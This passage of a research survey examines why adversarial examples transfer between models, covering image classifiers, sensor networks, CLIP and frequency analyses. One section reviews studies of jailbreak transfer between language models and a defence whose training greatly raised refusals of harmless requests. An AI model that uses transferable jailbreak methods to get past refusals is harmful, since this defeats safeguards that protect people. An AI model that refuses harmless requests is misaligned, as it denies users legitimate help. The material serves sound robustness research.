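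*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* estimates how much each kind of overlap between detectors contributes to transfer. Its 60 detectors combine six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Each estimate compares pairs of detectors that share one characteristic with pairs that do not, with the others held fixed. The paper uses two attacks: AutoAttack, which is a standard set of attacks, and CW–EOT, which searches for perturbations that still work after small random rotations, shifts and noise.

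| Shared by source and target | Extra transfer, AutoAttack | Extra transfer, CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Training data | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |

Sharing training data mattered about six times as much under one attack as under the other, so testing a single attack cannot establish how much transfer generally depends on training data. The training sets contained different types of fakes but all came from one collection of face videos, which limits how different they were.

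### Models with no classes in common

A harder test is to give the source and target models different classes. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer…?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) merged ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones and gave 15 to the source models and the other 15 to the target models. In the harder of their two splits, the source classes included dogs, trains and boats, and the target classes included cats and road vehicles. They generated adversarial examples by attacking two source networks together, then tested them on target models with six architectures.

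A targeted attack needs a class that the source model was trained on, so Inkawhich and colleagues looked for source classes that could serve as proxies for the target model's classes. They ran images from the source's classes through the target and recorded its predictions. If the target often classified trains as "large vehicle", an attacker could perturb an image towards "train" on the source and hope that the target would classify it as "large vehicle".

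They compared two ways of doing this, both limited to changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. The targeted momentum iterative method (TMIM) works on the source model's output and lowers its loss for the proxy class. The feature distribution attack (FDA) works on intermediate layers. For FDA, the researchers first trained small classifiers to estimate, from a layer's activations, the probability that the image showed a train. The attack then raises this estimate at several layers at once and pushes the activations away from their original values.

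| Target class | Proxy class | Chosen class, TMIM | Chosen class, FDA | Any wrong class, FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Train | 8.1% | 44.8% | 60.8% |
| Spider | Insect | 7.0% | 44.4% | 55.7% |
| House cat | Spaniel | 5.1% | 22.5% | 59.7% |
| Clothing | Instrument | 8.5% | 8.2% | 43.8% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 3.0% | 6.3% | 48.0% |
| Fungus | Fruit | 2.2% | 5.6% | 51.7% |

If FDA's errors had been spread evenly across the 14 wrong classes, each would have received 3% to 4% of the images. The results for "train" are about ten times that, while those for "boat" and "fruit" are only slightly above it. All these pairs were among the ten strongest the researchers found for this split. A target model may therefore often mistake real boats for large vehicles but rarely classify images perturbed towards "boat" as large vehicles.

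FDA's advantage suggests that some intermediate features are useful under both sets of labels. A detector for rows of windows, for example, could help one network recognise trains and another recognise buses. The source's final layer combines such features into classes that the target does not have, so an attack on the source's output may transfer poorly. FDA's advantage is therefore what we would expect under the internal-feature view.

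However, the comparison is not a clean test of that view. FDA attacks different layers from TMIM, but it also rewards large changes in the activations. Some of its advantage may also be unrelated to the change of labels, since the experiment did not compare the two methods on models with the same classes. An attack that makes the source's activations more like those for a train may do so by adding train-like textures to the image. A target could respond to these textures through quite different internal features, and the researchers did not compare the networks' internals.

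They also found that the target model made much the same confusions between the two sets of classes whatever its architecture, which favours the dataset-statistics view. They attribute this to the data, suggesting that related classes share both shapes and textures. Lizards and snakes, for example, both have scales.

They also attacked models trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, using source models trained on ImageNet. FDA caused errors in at least 75% of images for each of the twenty class pairs they tried. Targeted success ranged from 6.6% to 80.8%. The highest rate for a class without an exact equivalent in ImageNet was 59.5%, for "campsite" with "mountain tent" as the proxy.

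### Movement sensors

Datasets can differ more when the data are not photographs. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, attacked networks that recognise activities such as walking and sitting from 2.56 seconds of accelerometer readings. They tested transfer across different people, sensor positions and datasets.

When the source and target models were trained on data from different people, untargeted attacks transferred well but targeted ones failed. When the models used different sensor positions, transfer depended on the positions. From wrist to chest, untargeted success exceeded 90% and targeted success reached 80%, but from chest to ankle, untargeted success was at most 40% and targeted success was almost zero.

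Between whole datasets, the outcome depended on the pair and on the size of the perturbation. With readings scaled to run from −1 to 1, an iterated gradient attack succeeded as follows:

| Source dataset | Target dataset | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI (phone worn at the waist) | MHEALTH (sensors on chest, wrist and ankle) | 0.2% | 8.0% | 25.8% |
| Daily Log (phone and watch in daily life) | UCI | 7.1% | 33.4% | 55.1% |

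A limit of 0.9 allows changes of nearly half the full range, which could mask the original movement. The results at that limit are therefore weak evidence of transfer.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh also do not say whether their success rates exclude readings that the target already misclassified. They probably do, because the ankle network classified only 19% of unaltered chest readings correctly. Counting its existing errors would have put the success rate at around 81% before any attack, far above the 40% they report. But if those errors are excluded, the 40% describes only the small minority of chest readings that the ankle network classified correctly before the attack.

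They explain their results through shared non-robust patterns, and report that targeted attacks succeeded more often when the target was more accurate on the source's data. Their figures fit this link with accuracy only loosely. The chest network classified only 24% of wrist readings correctly, yet targeted attacks from wrist to chest reached a success rate of 80%. Networks trained on different people in the MHEALTH data were 67% to 81% accurate on each other's data, but targeted attacks between them failed. Accuracy on ordinary inputs may be a poor measure of whether two networks share the patterns an attacker exploits.

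### Image-text models trained on different collections

Recent work on image-text models involves much larger datasets. In CLIP, the best-known type, an image encoder and a text encoder learn to give matching pictures and captions similar outputs. Several organisations have trained CLIP models on their own datasets.

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a single perturbation that would work on any image and any CLIP model. They computed it on up to 64 source encoders, with a limit of 12/255, and tested it on nine others. Across the nine targets and eight image-classification datasets, the perturbation removed an average of 48.4% of the target's original accuracy when computed on one source encoder and 75.6% when computed on 64.

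Five of the nine targets came from OpenAI, which trained them on a collection that is not among the researchers' listed source datasets. The overall figure was 75.6%, so these five must have lost at least 56% of their accuracy on average, even if the other four lost all of theirs. The attack therefore worked well across separately assembled collections. But these collections come largely from the public web, so they probably share many images. Increasing the number of sources added architectures and training methods as well as datasets, so the gain from 48.4% to 75.6% does not measure the effect of more varied data.

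Huang and colleagues found that many adversarial perturbations contained shapes like buildings and fragments of text, while those computed on encoders trained on aerial and satellite images looked like such images. This suggests that a perturbation carries patterns from the source model's training data, as the dataset-statistics view predicts, but it does not show that these visible patterns fool the target model.

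Transfer is often weaker between different types of image-text model. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), attacks computed on one CLIP model succeeded about 84% of the time against another CLIP model, but only 32% to 50% of the time against ALBEF. ALBEF was trained on different data, but it also has a different design and training objective, so the gap cannot be attributed to the data alone.

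### What all photographs have in common

Different collections of photographs share regularities, including textures such as fur, brick and leaves, that could cause transfer in either of the disputed ways. The same texture could predict "train" in one dataset and "large vehicle" in another, so that both networks use it. Or the shared statistics could lead both networks to develop the same edge and texture detectors, whatever the labels. None of the experiments with photographs separates these possibilities, so the experiments can't be assigned to a single row of the four-case table given earlier.

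A cleaner pair of datasets would contain the same images but have different predictive patterns. Researchers could take one set of photographs and add two faint, unrelated patterns, p and q, to each picture, choosing the sign of each at random:

$$x = \text{photograph} + s_p\,p + s_q\,q, \qquad s_p, s_q \in \{-1, +1\}$$

Datasets P and Q contain the same images but label them differently. The label in P is s_p, the sign of pattern p, and the label in Q is s_q, the sign of pattern q. The pattern that predicts the label in one dataset is useless for predicting it in the other. If p changes each pixel value by 2/255, an attacker with a limit of 4/255 can turn +p into −p and fool an accurate network trained on P. The altered image looks like any other image in the two datasets, and its label in Q has not changed, so an accurate network trained on Q should still classify it correctly.

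Actual attacks on the P network might also change other things. If they often fooled the Q network, the cause would have to be something other than a shared predictive pattern, such as internal features that both networks had learned from the photographs, or a weakness of their common architecture. Comparing the networks' internals would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The opposite experiment would add the same predictive pattern to images with very different statistics, such as photographs and random coloured shapes, or photographs with different spatial frequencies removed. If adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on these sets, that would show that transfer does not require natural-image statistics, though both networks might still have developed the same internal detector for the added pattern. In both experiments, the networks should start from independent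 random weights, because pretraining on ImageNet would reintroduce the overlap that the datasets were designed to remove.

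## Models that share their data but not their representations

The experiments so far varied the training data. The converse experiment keeps the data fixed and varies what the models learn from them. A fall in transfer is then ambiguous if the models also rely on different predictive patterns.

### A signal that only one model can use

Tramèr and colleagues tested the hypothesis that attacks transfer between any two models that are accurate on a task and easy to fool directly. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. The quadratic model can also weigh products of two pixels. Both were more than 98% accurate, and perturbations with an L2 norm of 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

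The researchers then added a signal to two pixels near the centre of every image, allowing pixel values to be negative. The two pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. This is an "exclusive or" (XOR) relation, in which neither pixel is informative alone but the pair determines the class.

A linear model cannot use such a signal. Call the two pixel values p and q, and suppose that each is 1 or −1. To separate the classes by these pixels, a linear score ap + bq + c would have to be positive for both kinds of 7 and negative for both kinds of 3. Adding the two scores for 7s, and then the two for 3s, gives

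$$(a+b+c) + (-a-b+c) = 2c > 0, \qquad (a-b+c) + (-a+b+c) = 2c < 0$$

and no value of c satisfies both. The quadratic model needs only the product pq, which is 1 for every 7 and −1 for every 3.

Both models were still easy to fool, but ordinary gradient perturbations fooled only the linear model, and sign changes in the centre pixels fooled only the quadratic one. An attacker who wanted to fool both had to combine the two kinds of perturbation. The pessimistic hypothesis is therefore false as a general claim.

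Both explanations of transfer can account for this. On the dataset-statistics view, the images contain two predictive patterns, the shape of the digit and the product of the centre pixels, and the models rely on different ones. The researchers added the second pattern themselves, so this explanation is not ad hoc. On the internal-feature view, the quadratic model computes a product that the linear model cannot compute, so the two have no common feature for an attack to disturb. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because changing the type of model changed both its features and the pattern it relied on. The added pattern was also a perfect predictor, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset has a similar property.

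Smaller differences between models should have smaller effects. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies sets of models that fit the same data about equally well, and proves that for linear models transfer depends directly on how similar the models are. It is easy to see why. The most damaging perturbation of L2 size ε against weights w moves the input along w, so it changes the score of another model, with weights w′, by

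$$\epsilon\,\frac{w \cdot w'}{\|w\|} = \epsilon\,\|w'\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two lists of weights. But a linear model has nothing inside it except the function it computes, so this result says little about internal features.

### Changing the representation without changing the function

Networks with hidden layers allow the two to come apart. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse networks with two linear layers, which compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

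$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

so one can transform the hidden layer by Q, undo the transformation in the output layer, and leave every output unchanged. The rotated networks described earlier are a special case. A general Q can also stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes which inputs the hidden layer represents as similar. To show how much freedom this gives, Braun and colleagues arranged one network's hidden representations in the shape of an elephant while it still solved its task perfectly.

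They also show that the same hidden representations can support different functions. A network's hidden layer must reflect the task if the network has to withstand noise in its weights, but not if it only has to withstand noise in its inputs.

The same input attacks fool all networks that compute the same function, so any intervention on representations that lowers transfer must also have changed the function on some inputs. Internal features may still be the reason it changed.

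### Decorrelated features

Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, ran an experiment close to the one proposed earlier, in which a penalty pushes one network's activations away from another's. They first trained pairs of convolutional networks on MNIST while forcing the two networks' weights to be far apart. This did not affect transfer. The late-layer features of the two networks were still almost linear functions of each other, however far apart their weights were.

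They then trained pairs of networks side by side with a penalty on this linear relationship. For each batch of digits, let Z₁ and Z₂ be the two networks' activations at a late layer, and let Ẑ₂ be the best linear prediction of Z₂ from Z₁. With Z̄₂ as the average of Z₂, the penalty rises with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|Z_2 - \hat{Z}_2\|^2}{\|Z_2 - \bar{Z}_2\|^2}$$

which is 1 if one network's features perfectly predict the other's and 0 if they do not help at all. In an example where the researchers reduced each network's features to one number per digit, R² was 0.991 for an ordinary pair and 0.605 for a decorrelated one.

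Transfer fell considerably for both convolutional and fully connected networks. The reduction was smaller for larger perturbations, perhaps because they took the digits too far from the training data. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 94.5% to 95.4% for the convolutional networks and falling from 98.2% to 96.2% for the fully connected ones.

A network could not have satisfied this penalty just by rotating or stretching its hidden layer, because the linear prediction can undo those changes. It could have satisfied it by filling the layer with irrelevant variation, such as the slant of the digit, and giving that variation no weight in the output. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the related point that two models can keep the same information about a task while discarding different irrelevant details. But variation that never affects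 the output cannot lower transfer, so the networks must have learned different functions on perturbed digits, even though they were about as accurate as before on ordinary ones.

Wiedeman and Wang suspect that decorrelation made the networks learn different non-robust patterns. If so, the result fits the dataset-statistics view as well as the internal-feature view. They did not run the planted-pattern test proposed earlier to check this, and they do not report how easily direct attacks fooled the decorrelated classifiers.

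In a further experiment, the researchers built an autoencoder with two six-layer pathways that shared some layers, so the features in those layers were identical. They then attacked both pathways at once. The more layers the pathways shared, the less often either of them produced a digit that a classifier labelled correctly. A perturbation that disturbs a shared layer affects everything downstream of it, which is the mechanism the internal-feature view proposes. However, separately trained networks do not share weights as these pathways did.

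Decorrelation has had mixed results on harder data. In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) tried a version that needs less computation on groups of networks that classify heart rhythms. On recordings with one channel and four classes, a medium-strength PGD attack on the whole group reduced accuracy to 2.8% for ordinary networks and 15.1% for decorrelated ones. On recordings with twelve channels and nine classes, decorrelation did not help, and accuracy under the weakest attack was 28.8% with it and 33.0% without. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that networks share more weaknesses when inputs have more dimensions, and that more classes make it harder to keep features uncorrelated when all of them must predict the same labels.

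### Slightly robust source models

Adversarial training also changes what a network learns from fixed data. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used a ResNet50 as the source and varied the L2 size of the perturbations it was trained to withstand. A size of 0.1 gives only slight protection, since a perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each color value by less than a tenth of a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

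The researchers perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs towards randomly chosen classes, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. To test whether attacks also transferred the features of the penultimate layer, the last before the output, they perturbed one photograph until that layer of the source network responded to it much as it did to a second, unrelated photograph. They then measured the cosine similarity between the target network's responses to the two.

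| Target network | Chosen class, ordinary source | Chosen class, source robust to 0.1 | Chosen class, source robust to 1 | Similarity, ordinary source | Similarity, source robust to 0.1 | Similarity, source robust to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
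| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The top three networks are convolutional, like the source, and the bottom two are transformers. Attacks from the ordinary source almost never made a transformer choose the intended class, but attacks from slightly robust sources often did. The similarities are best compared within a row, because CLIP's similarity is above 0.5 even where the attack almost always fails, so its responses to any two photographs may be fairly alike.

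*Uncovering Universal Features* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) concludes that slightly robust networks have "universal features", which overlap with the features of every other network trained on the same data. According to the paper, the features of ordinary networks overlap much less with one another. If this is right, studying one slightly robust network could reveal a lot about all the ordinary ones.

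However, Springer and colleagues count two networks' features as overlapping when the input patterns that affect one network's features also affect the other's. Networks can meet this definition without sharing internal features, as in the earlier example of fur, so the evidence fits both explanations.

The finding that ordinary networks overlap little is also uncertain. An attack usually exploits the weakness that is easiest to exploit, which may be peculiar to the source, so poor transfer does not show that two networks have little in common. Transfer also depends heavily on the choice of attack. With the same ordinary source and Xception target, switching from the standard training loss to one that directly raises the chosen class's score increased targeted transfer from 10.4% to 45.9%.

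Robust training also changes which predictive patterns a network uses. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust sources do worse because they ignore many of the non-robust patterns that ordinary networks use, so attacks computed on them don't alter those patterns. At the highest robustness tested, similarity was back at or below its original level for seven of the eight convolutional targets.

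One can reproduce this rise and fall with linear models, which have no hidden layers at all. Suppose, with invented weights, that ordinary models compute the score x₁ + 10x₂ ± 20x₃. The first coordinate is a robust pattern and the second a non-robust one. The third is unrelated to the label, and its sign varies at random between models. A slightly robust model ignores the third coordinate and gives the second less weight, while a very robust model uses only the first. An attack of L2 size 1 then shifts an ordinary target's score in the attacker's favour by these amounts:

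| Source | Weights | Shift in the target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 10, ±20) | 22.4 if the signs match, −13.4 if they differ, 4.5 on average |
| Slightly robust | (1, 5, 0) | 10.0 |
| Very robust | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 |

The slightly robust source does best on average because its attack doesn't move the input to exploit a weakness that the target may not share. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* suggests that the shared patterns in photographs might be small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. It argues that many non-robust features respond to these parts, which one would expect any accurate classifier to use.

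Robust sources also have an advantage in untargeted attacks, but it is smaller. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. The table gives the average accuracy of eight larger target networks of each kind under attacks from four smaller sources, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer.

| Source | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
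|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial examples from robust sources lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by only about six points more than examples from ordinary sources did. The largest effect was between robust networks. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives networks similar robust features. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that robust classifiers become sensitive to similar regions of the input, even when their architectures differ, while ordinary classifiers show almost no such similarity. This similarity is between the functions the networks compute, and it could exist whether or not their hidden layers match.

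### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

The opposite approach is to keep the networks unchanged and apply the attack at a different point. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found that attacks on an image classifier's input transfer, but attacks on its hidden activations do not.

The researchers used ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. They looked for a single perturbation that would move a set of 20 images from one class to another. Input perturbations fooled new networks nearly as often as they fooled the source network, but perturbations of hidden activations rarely transferred, even when the researchers computed them on several networks at once. Those applied at the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because early layers had diverged less. All these perturbations were large. The smallest limit on their size was 0.25 per value,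 a quarter of the full input range if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

The researchers found the same pattern in language models. Attacks on internal vectors almost always failed to transfer between independently developed models, but often transferred among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in their fine-tuning. The researchers compared the models' activations using cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment (CKA). Cosine similarity compares activations coordinate by coordinate, so a random rotation destroys it. A rotation does not affect CKA, which compares which inputs each model represents as similar.

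| Pairs of models | Cosine similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Some independent pairs thus had very similar activations apart from a change of coordinates, but this similarity does not seem to have been enough for attacks on internal vectors to transfer. Versions of one model share coordinates, but they also compute similar functions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of shared coordinates.

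These results rule out a simple form of the internal-feature view, that attacks transfer because separately trained networks use the same neurons or directions. They do not count against the version Stevinson and colleagues defend, which allows for rotation.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* also offers an explanation for why two earlier studies found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between models that take both images and text, although text jailbreaks did. (A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with requests it has learned to refuse.) In many of these models, an adapter converts the output of an image encoder into vectors that a language model can process. The adapters do this in different ways, so altering an image has an effect similar to altering hidden activations. When the researchers instead attacked the vectors the adapter produced, the attacks transferred.

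But an image is still an input, so if image jailbreaks fail to transfer, these models must compute different functions on perturbed images. Their different adapters are a plausible reason. Different internals may prevent transfer here, but the adapters change representation and function together.

### Similarity and transfer in language models

If shared internal features cause transfer, attacks should transfer best between the most similar models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open language models, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, on the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts. They measured the similarity of two models using 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then checked how much the two models' sets overlapped.

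The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength against one predicted its success against the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity looks more like a sufficient condition for transfer than a necessary one. The researchers measured similarity at a layer four-fifths of the way through each model because this layer predicted transfer best, which may exaggerate the relationship. They also used a fixed collection of prompts, so the comparison shows that similar models are vulnerable to the same prompts, not that attacks computed on one model work on another.

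*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks computed on source models and found that transfer rose with CKA similarity within families of related models, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Across families the correlation was −0.34, and the correlations for three other similarity measures also changed from positive to negative. Models within a family often share training data, architecture and training methods, any of which could make both their representations and their weaknesses alike. The paper cites earlier work in which more overlap in training data increased both similarity and transfer.

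To test whether similarity between models improves transfer, Angell and colleagues made three pairs of models more similar by training one model of each pair, the student, on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. For one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks, including new ones computed on the student, then transferred better from the student to the model it had imitated. The researchers conclude that the added similarity caused the improvement.

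But this training directly makes the student's outputs more like the other model's, and the student's representations may change only as a consequence. The timing does not settle the matter either, because representational similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different course. Angell and colleagues attribute the mismatch to having measured similarity at only one layer.

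Wertheizer and colleagues tried the reverse, as a defence. They trained a small add-on that lowers a model's CKA similarity to a second model, the anchor, on harmful prompts. Other training goals preserved its normal answers and encouraged it to refuse harmful requests. For the model Mistral, the success rate of transferred attacks fell from 36% to about 1%. The researchers present this as evidence that transfer depends on shared representations, but their own tests with different amounts of repulsion from the anchor cast doubt on that:

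| Weight on repulsion | Similarity to the anchor on harmful prompts | Success of transferred attacks | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.0% | +32.4 points |
| 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.0% | +76.4 points |
| 0.7 (final version) | 0.28 | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.5% | +49.0 points |

Transferred attacks failed just as completely without any repulsion, when similarity was about twice as high as in the final version. Training the model to refuse was enough to stop them. The right amount of repulsion seems to have helped mainly by keeping the model from also refusing harmless requests.

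Direct attacks also succeeded less often against the defended models, in 21 of the 25 combinations of five models and five kinds of attack. This general gain in robustness could explain some of the drop in transfer.

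## The frequencies of adversarial perturbations

An ideal test of whether a dataset's statistics determine which perturbations work would change those statistics without removing any information from the images. Rearranging the images' spatial frequencies does this.

### Splitting an image into waves

The cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and make up its broad shading. High-frequency waves alternate every pixel or two and make up its fine detail. For a row of N pixels x₀ to x_{N−1}, the strength of wave k is

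$$g_k = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_0 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}}, \quad \lambda_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}} \text{ for } k > 0$$

A photograph has waves in two directions, so a 32 by 32 pixel image gives a 32 by 32 grid of wave strengths for each colour. The Fourier transform gives a similar grid using a slightly different set of waves.

Take a row of four pixels that darkens from left to right, and two perturbations that change every pixel by 0.02:

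| | Pixel values | Wave 0 | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Shading perturbation | 0.02, 0.02, −0.02, −0.02 | 0 | 0.037 | 0 | −0.015 |
| Alternating perturbation | 0.02, −0.02, 0.02, −0.02 | 0 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.037 |

A perturbation's energy in a band of frequencies is the sum of the squared strengths of its waves in that band. The energies of all the bands add up to the perturbation's squared L2 size. The two perturbations are equally large, but the first has 85% of its energy in wave 1 and the second has 85% in wave 3.

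A model's sensitivity in a band is a separate quantity. One way to measure it is the margin, which is the smallest L2 change that alters the model's answer when the attacker may use only waves from that band. For a linear classifier with score w·x, the margin in band S is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|P_S\, w\|}$$

where P_S w is the part of w that lies in the band. Suppose that the score is 1 and that w has a weight of 3 on a low-frequency wave and 4 on a high-frequency one. An unrestricted attack needs a change of 0.2 and puts 64% of its energy in the high frequency. An attacker who may use only the low frequency still succeeds with a change of 0.33. Perturbations can therefore be mostly high-frequency even though the model is nearly as easy to fool at low frequencies.

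### The idea of high-frequency noise

Many researchers assumed adversarial perturbations were high-frequency noise because people barely notice them. Some proposed defending against them with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) provided good evidence that fine detail matters to networks. The researchers trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images that kept only their high frequencies. The images looked almost blank until the researchers rescaled them, yet a classifier could still label more than 50% of them correctly, choosing from 1,000 classes. Photographs thus contain predictive patterns that people hardly see. Ilyas and colleagues welcomed this result as a complement to their own work on non-robust patterns.

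Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, presented eight CIFAR-10 photographs that a ResNet18 classified correctly from their high frequencies alone. It misclassified the low-frequency versions, although these looked almost identical to the originals. The researchers picked these photographs to illustrate the effect, so the examples do not show how common it is. The researchers also suggested that attackers can create adversarial examples by perturbing the high frequencies.

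Networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples does not seem to come only from their use of high frequencies. Wang and colleagues blurred the filters in a trained network's first layer, which makes the network respond less to fine detail. Its accuracy under a PGD attack with an L∞ limit of 0.03 rose from 0.3% to only 8.6%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network was 40.3% accurate under the same attack.

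Measurements by Yin and colleagues suggest why blurring helps so little. The researchers added waves of a single frequency to CIFAR-10 images and found that an ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. PGD perturbations made against an ordinary network were spread about evenly over the spectrum, so they are high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, whose energy is concentrated at low frequencies. Perturbations made against an adversarially trained network, like photographs, were concentrated at low frequencies.

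### Low-frequency attacks and the choice of dataset

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, restricted attacks on ImageNet classifiers to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies and measured transfer. In the main comparison, each attack could use 128 by 128 of the 299 by 299 waves, about 18% of them. Low frequencies always worked best, so their advantage did not come merely from giving the attack fewer directions to search.

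Untargeted low-frequency attacks transferred much better than unrestricted ones to an adversarially trained network and to four leading defences built on it, but the restriction did not improve transfer between ordinary networks. Sharma and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks also share weaknesses at higher frequencies, and that the defences had mainly removed these higher-frequency weaknesses. The low-frequency perturbations were visible at the study's limit of 16/255 per pixel value.

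On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies weakened it. Attacks transferred from one adversarially trained network made another misclassify 38.1% of images when all frequencies were allowed, and 20.0% when only the lowest 4 by 4 were. Without any attack, the network misclassified 12.9%. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference from ImageNet to the small size of CIFAR-10 images, which limits how varied their spectrum can be.

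Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset. They measured which frequencies of a perturbation most affected the output of ResNet-18 classifiers. These were mainly high for CIFAR-10 but low to medium for ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet. The pattern was the same in VGG-16, and it persisted when they shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, which suggests that image size does not fully explain it.

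The datasets also differed in how much ordinary accuracy depended on low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images and tested the resulting networks on normal images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The networks were therefore most vulnerable at low frequencies on the datasets where those frequencies were most useful, as the dataset-statistics view predicts.

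*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary vision transformer relies less on high frequencies when trained on ImageNet than when trained on CIFAR-10. But these datasets also differ in their classes, image quality and number of images, so comparing them cannot show which difference is responsible. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that a perturbation's spectrum depends on both the dataset and the model's own frequency bias.

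### Flipping the frequencies

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, changed the data directly. They began with an artificial task in 100 dimensions, where one direction carried information about the label and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers learned the task perfectly. Its median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 when the attacker could use all the others. The network had placed its boundary mainly across the informative direction, but it was still sensitive to changes in the noise directions. A logistic regression had a median margin of 38.3 in those 99 directions, so some of the deep network's sensitivity came from something other than the statistics of the task.

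For real images, the researchers measured margins in a series of small frequency bands, from lowest to highest. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had fairly even margins across the spectrum.

This pattern could have come from the networks' design. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of the wave strengths in every image, so that the strength of the lowest frequency went to the highest and vice versa, and trained new networks on the flipped images. In the four-pixel example, the strengths (1.000, 0.446, 0, 0.032) become (0.032, 0, 0.446, 1.000), and the smooth row becomes the jagged row (0.51, −0.86, 0.45, −0.03). The flip is exactly reversible, so it loses no information, and it preserves the L2 distance between any two images. Every predictive pattern is therefore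 still present and just as fragile under an L2 attack, but at a different frequency.

On flipped MNIST and ImageNet, the margins also flipped, becoming small at high frequencies and large at low ones, though they were not an exact mirror image of the original margins. On CIFAR-10, the margins showed no clear change, as one would expect given that they were already even across frequencies.

| Dataset and network | Trained and tested on originals | Trained and tested on flipped images | Trained on originals, tested on flipped images |
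|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.4% | 99.3% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 91.2% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 68.1% | 0.3% |

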